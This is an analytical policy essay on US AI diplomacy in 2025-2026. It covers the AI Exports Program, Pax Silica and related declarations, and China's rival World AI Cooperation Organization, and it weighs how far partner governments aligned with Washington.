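Apart from its talks with China, the Trump administration mainly offers other governments American technology and a place in the supply chains behind it. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads much of this work. According to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he told the Financial Times in June 2026 that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation. He also wanted an American alternative to projects like the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thought could lead countries to pay for inefficient copies of each other's technology.

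### The American AI Exports Program

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. The Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reported that Helberg has called it "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative".

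Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips and servers, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health. An American company must lead each consortium, and the company that supplies the model must be at least 51 per cent American-owned. Foreign companies other than Chinese ones can join. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese technology as nearly total.

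For hardware, the department presumes a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This threshold is hard to meet because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it probably has more to do with American jobs than with security.

Applicants must also name a target country and the foreign competitors there. Their case is stronger if American help could win a customer from a Chinese supplier, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The chosen groups may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of their export licences and priority referrals for federal finance.

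Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants software to help nurses in rural clinics decide which patients need a doctor. A consortium could supply everything from the servers to the application, with American diplomats helping to arrange the sale. Kenya would sign a commercial contract and owe the United States nothing under international law. But if the ministry wanted to know how often the model misses malaria, or how well it works in Swahili, it would have to write tests for these into the contract. The selection criteria Mondaq lists cover cybersecurity, export controls and the system's end use, but not independent testing of the model.

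Kenya would also depend on decisions in Washington. A clinic relying on one of the Anthropic models that Washington restricted in June 2026 would have needed a substitute immediately.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It has since picked 33 consortia and renamed the programme American SI Exports (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). These numbers show that companies want the government's help, but not that the programme has produced any additional sales. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A good test would be whether countries about to buy Chinese systems choose American ones instead.

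### Agreements with four partners

Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) cited the technology pact with the United Kingdom as an example of the partnerships that would help American exporters. The two governments signed it in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements with Washington in October. All three, called Technology Prosperity Deals, are non-binding memoranda that cover AI among other technologies.

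These deals do more for safety than the exports programme. Under them, the governments plan for the US institute to work with its British, Japanese and Korean counterparts on measurement and understanding the most advanced models. The deals refer to "secure" AI, which fits the Trump administration's vocabulary, but the planned work is much like what the institutes did under Biden.

Japan also has memoranda with Washington on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology, which the two governments cited in December 2025 in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. AI is therefore one part of a larger economic bargain, and a Japanese official deciding whether to criticise American AI policy has to consider the other parts.

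India's agreement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, concentrates on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, according to *Allies and partners*, a policy brief from the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington. At a signing ceremony in New Delhi in February 2026, Helberg said the partnership would counter efforts that might constrain technological progress (News On AIR, *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation*, 2026).

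### Pax Silica

The document India signed that day was the Pax Silica Declaration. Pax Silica is a group of governments that the United States founded to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed first, on 12 December 2025. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, they "encourage" joint projects, "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to cooperate on investment security. They called trustworthy AI systems "essential" but did not agree on how to test for trustworthiness.

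The group grew quickly. Ten members joined around its second summit in June 2026, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. (Other counts differ slightly, partly over whether to include Taiwan.)

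At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a statement that American officials call the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the same name as the earlier agreement with India. The signatories support regulation that encourages growth, joint research, private investment, and both open and closed models. They want companies and citizens to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI. In this passage, testing is something developers should be free to do, whereas at Seoul governments had wanted tests to show whether a model was dangerous.

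Helberg said at the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that to be sovereign, a country needed to contribute to "tomorrow's breakthroughs" but did not need to build every layer of technology itself. He called this innovation sovereignty. This is a better argument than Kratsios's definition of sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, because a country that helps produce something its partners need has some power over them. The Netherlands has this power because it makes essential chipmaking machines, whereas a country that only buys the finished system lacks it.

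The United States and nine other Pax Silica members went further on 15 November 2026 in the San Francisco Declaration (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten agreed on what they should protect, from chip designs and software to ports and energy networks, and resolved to set up working groups. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence for some participants.

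The declaration covers software and knowledge whose theft or misuse could threaten national security. A stolen frontier model would fit that description, so the signatories have some basis for cooperating to stop such thefts, but they did not promise to report them to each other. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that they plan to agree on a joint list of technologies to protect. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

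| Arrangement | Members | What they agreed to do | Legal form | Safety or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports programme | Companies, in 33 consortia | Offer packages abroad with US government help | Executive order and commercial contracts | Cybersecurity and end-use criteria |
| Technology Prosperity Deals | The US with Britain, Japan and South Korea separately | Cooperate on AI and other technologies | Non-binding memoranda | Joint work by the institutes |
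| AI Opportunity Partnership (February 2026) | The US and India | Favour innovation in regulation; build digital infrastructure | Political commitment | No known testing duty |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains and investment security | Political commitment | A reference to "trustworthy systems" |
| AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | 35 governments | Support growth, research and private investment | Political commitment | No testing duty |
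| San Francisco Declaration | 10 governments | Protect key technologies; set up working groups | Political commitment | A proposed group on "SI security and resilience" |

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* listed the usual criticisms of the group: that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still thought it the best available group for its purpose, but found few tangible results by the summer. These included a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise port logistics in Panama. Tracking goods through ports could also help enforce export controls on chips.

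These texts are voluntary, which suits an administration that rejects global governance. The Action Plan criticized international codes of conduct partly for being vague, but Washington did not object to the vagueness of these texts. It seems to mind vague promises less when it agrees with their purpose.

### The G7 and the G20

The United States has also kept working in older groups such as the G7, whose ministers met in Montréal in December 2025, shortly before the first Pax Silica summit. According to the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), they made commitments on AI for growth, quantum technologies and supply chain security, and agreed on a blueprint to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. Two years earlier, the G7 had issued a code of conduct on risk for AI developers. Canada held the presidency in 2025, so the United States was not the only member interested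 in growth.

In 2026, France took over the presidency of the G7 and the United States took over that of the G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies. Washington chose fewer regulatory burdens, affordable energy with secure supply chains, and new technologies as the themes for its G20 year. A G20 presidency can set the agenda, but summit declarations are political rather than legal commitments, and members adopt them by consensus. The United States could therefore keep a proposal for an AI regulator out of the final text, though China could also block an attack on AI regulation.

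### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Arab48, the members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states. The Asian members include Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan.

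The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese account, EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), gives the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and "global governance" of AI so that the technology develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. Its legal form is probably stronger than that of Pax Silica, because it is an independent intergovernmental organisation, which normally takes a treaty to create. But it may have no more power over AI, since the Chinese account mentions no authority to inspect developers or set binding rules for them.

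Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the organisation some prestige. In June, the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, had dismissed both the organisation and the United Nations' work, telling governments to "dispel the myth of AI global governance", IANS reported. An organisation that China founded and hosts gives more reason to worry about Chinese influence than the UN, which is open to every state.

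China makes much the same complaint about the American group. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying, when reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". Pax Silica is deliberately exclusive because its members want to keep some technology from adversaries. That aim is reasonable for chip designs, but less so for common safety rules.

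### Did American policy change what others did?

Since 2025 several governments have changed their AI policies in ways similar to the United States. The Atlantic Council sees "growing alignment" between the United States and other Western countries, and cites the EU's proposal to delay parts of its AI Act, Canada's AI strategy task force and Singapore's national strategy. But these governments may have been responding to the same problem rather than copying each other.

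The EU has postponed the strictest duties in its AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants. Under the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the duties for uses such as hiring and credit begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices begin in August 2028, a year later than planned.

The timing is consistent with American pressure. Vance attacked European technology rules in February 2025, and the Commission proposed the delay that November. But Europe had strong reasons of its own. The technical standards for complying with the rules were late. In a report for the Commission in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had also warned that regulation was holding back European technology companies. The Atlantic Council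 itself attributes the change in Western countries to a wish to revive sluggish economies.

The details of the delay also suggest that American pressure was not its main cause. European lawmakers left in place the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, most of them American companies, and added bans aimed at AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. If they had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, they would probably have started with the rules for the largest American developers. American pressure may have made the delay longer or easier to pass, but the missing standards alone would have made the original date hard to keep.

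The evidence of American influence is stronger for Britain. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers had just declined to sign the Paris statement and wanted good relations with Trump. Yet the British institute changed its name four months before the American one did, and it had studied cyberattacks and dangerous biology from the start, so Washington probably influenced its name more than its testing.

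Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed for more clearly domestic reasons. It died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and parliament's session ended. Trump took office two weeks later, and his policy may help explain why Canada has been slow to propose a replacement. Canada attended the first Pax Silica meetings without joining, according to The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. It also welcomed the UN's scientific panel.

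Japan and India have cooperated with Washington without aligning with it exclusively. Japan signed the Paris statement in 2025 and the military AI declaration at A Coruña in 2026, both of which the United States refused to sign. Japan also joined every American arrangement open to it. India endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach with Washington while supporting a strictly advisory UN panel. These positions are compatible because none of the texts requires either government to leave another group or drop its own laws.

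American policy may also have pushed partners away. Many of them now want "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over the technology they depend on. The Atlantic Council attributes part of this to fear that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. Governments from Brazil to Germany are considering ways to favour local companies or keep data at home, though the Council judged this "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 must have strengthened the fear. But Europe has long sought sovereignty, and the EU's first law to build up its own chip industry dates from 2023.

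The EU's entry into Pax Silica shows both tendencies. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission presented its signature as a contribution to "the EU's tech sovereignty" and pointed out that it had just adopted a package of measures with that aim. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* called the decision a capitulation that confirmed Europe as a technological periphery of Washington. "Capitulation" is too strong a word for a non-binding text that leaves European law unchanged. The article's point about dependence is stronger, since the United States, which founded the group, controls most of the frontier models and cloud services its members will use.

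### Has the United States left the field to China?

Some of the record supports this view. The United States was nearly alone in voting against the UN panel's members, while China supported both the panel and a leading role for the UN. The Atlantic Council describes how Beijing appeals to developing countries with open models and joint proposals at the UN. China gained its own organisation in Shanghai a month after Landau ridiculed the idea.

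Supporters of the American approach can answer that 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity statement, more than the number that founded the Chinese organisation. Pax Silica's members also matter more to the supply of advanced AI, because they include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A government that wants the best chips has a strong reason to stay on good terms with this group, even if it disagrees with the speeches.

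Both sides are partly right because they consider different kinds of influence. The United States has strong influence where it has something to sell or withhold. China has gained most in forums where votes and attendance matter, although the number of countries that helped found its organisation is weak evidence of their loyalty. Brazil, for example, joined the organisation but also signed the Paris statement. Many kinds of UN members supported the panel for reasons that had little to do with China.

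Partners are moving towards the US position on growth, investment and the pace of regulation, but much less so on international governance. The EU joined Pax Silica a month after ratifying the Council of Europe's AI treaty. South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, and the Netherlands, which joined later, had together sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI. These governments apparently want both American technology and some international rules.

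Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation in Shanghai. This has probably caused it few problems so far, because neither side is known to demand that members choose. Kazakhstan would have to choose if Washington made access to advanced chips depend on staying out of the Chinese organisation, or if China asked members to adopt standards that American systems could not meet.
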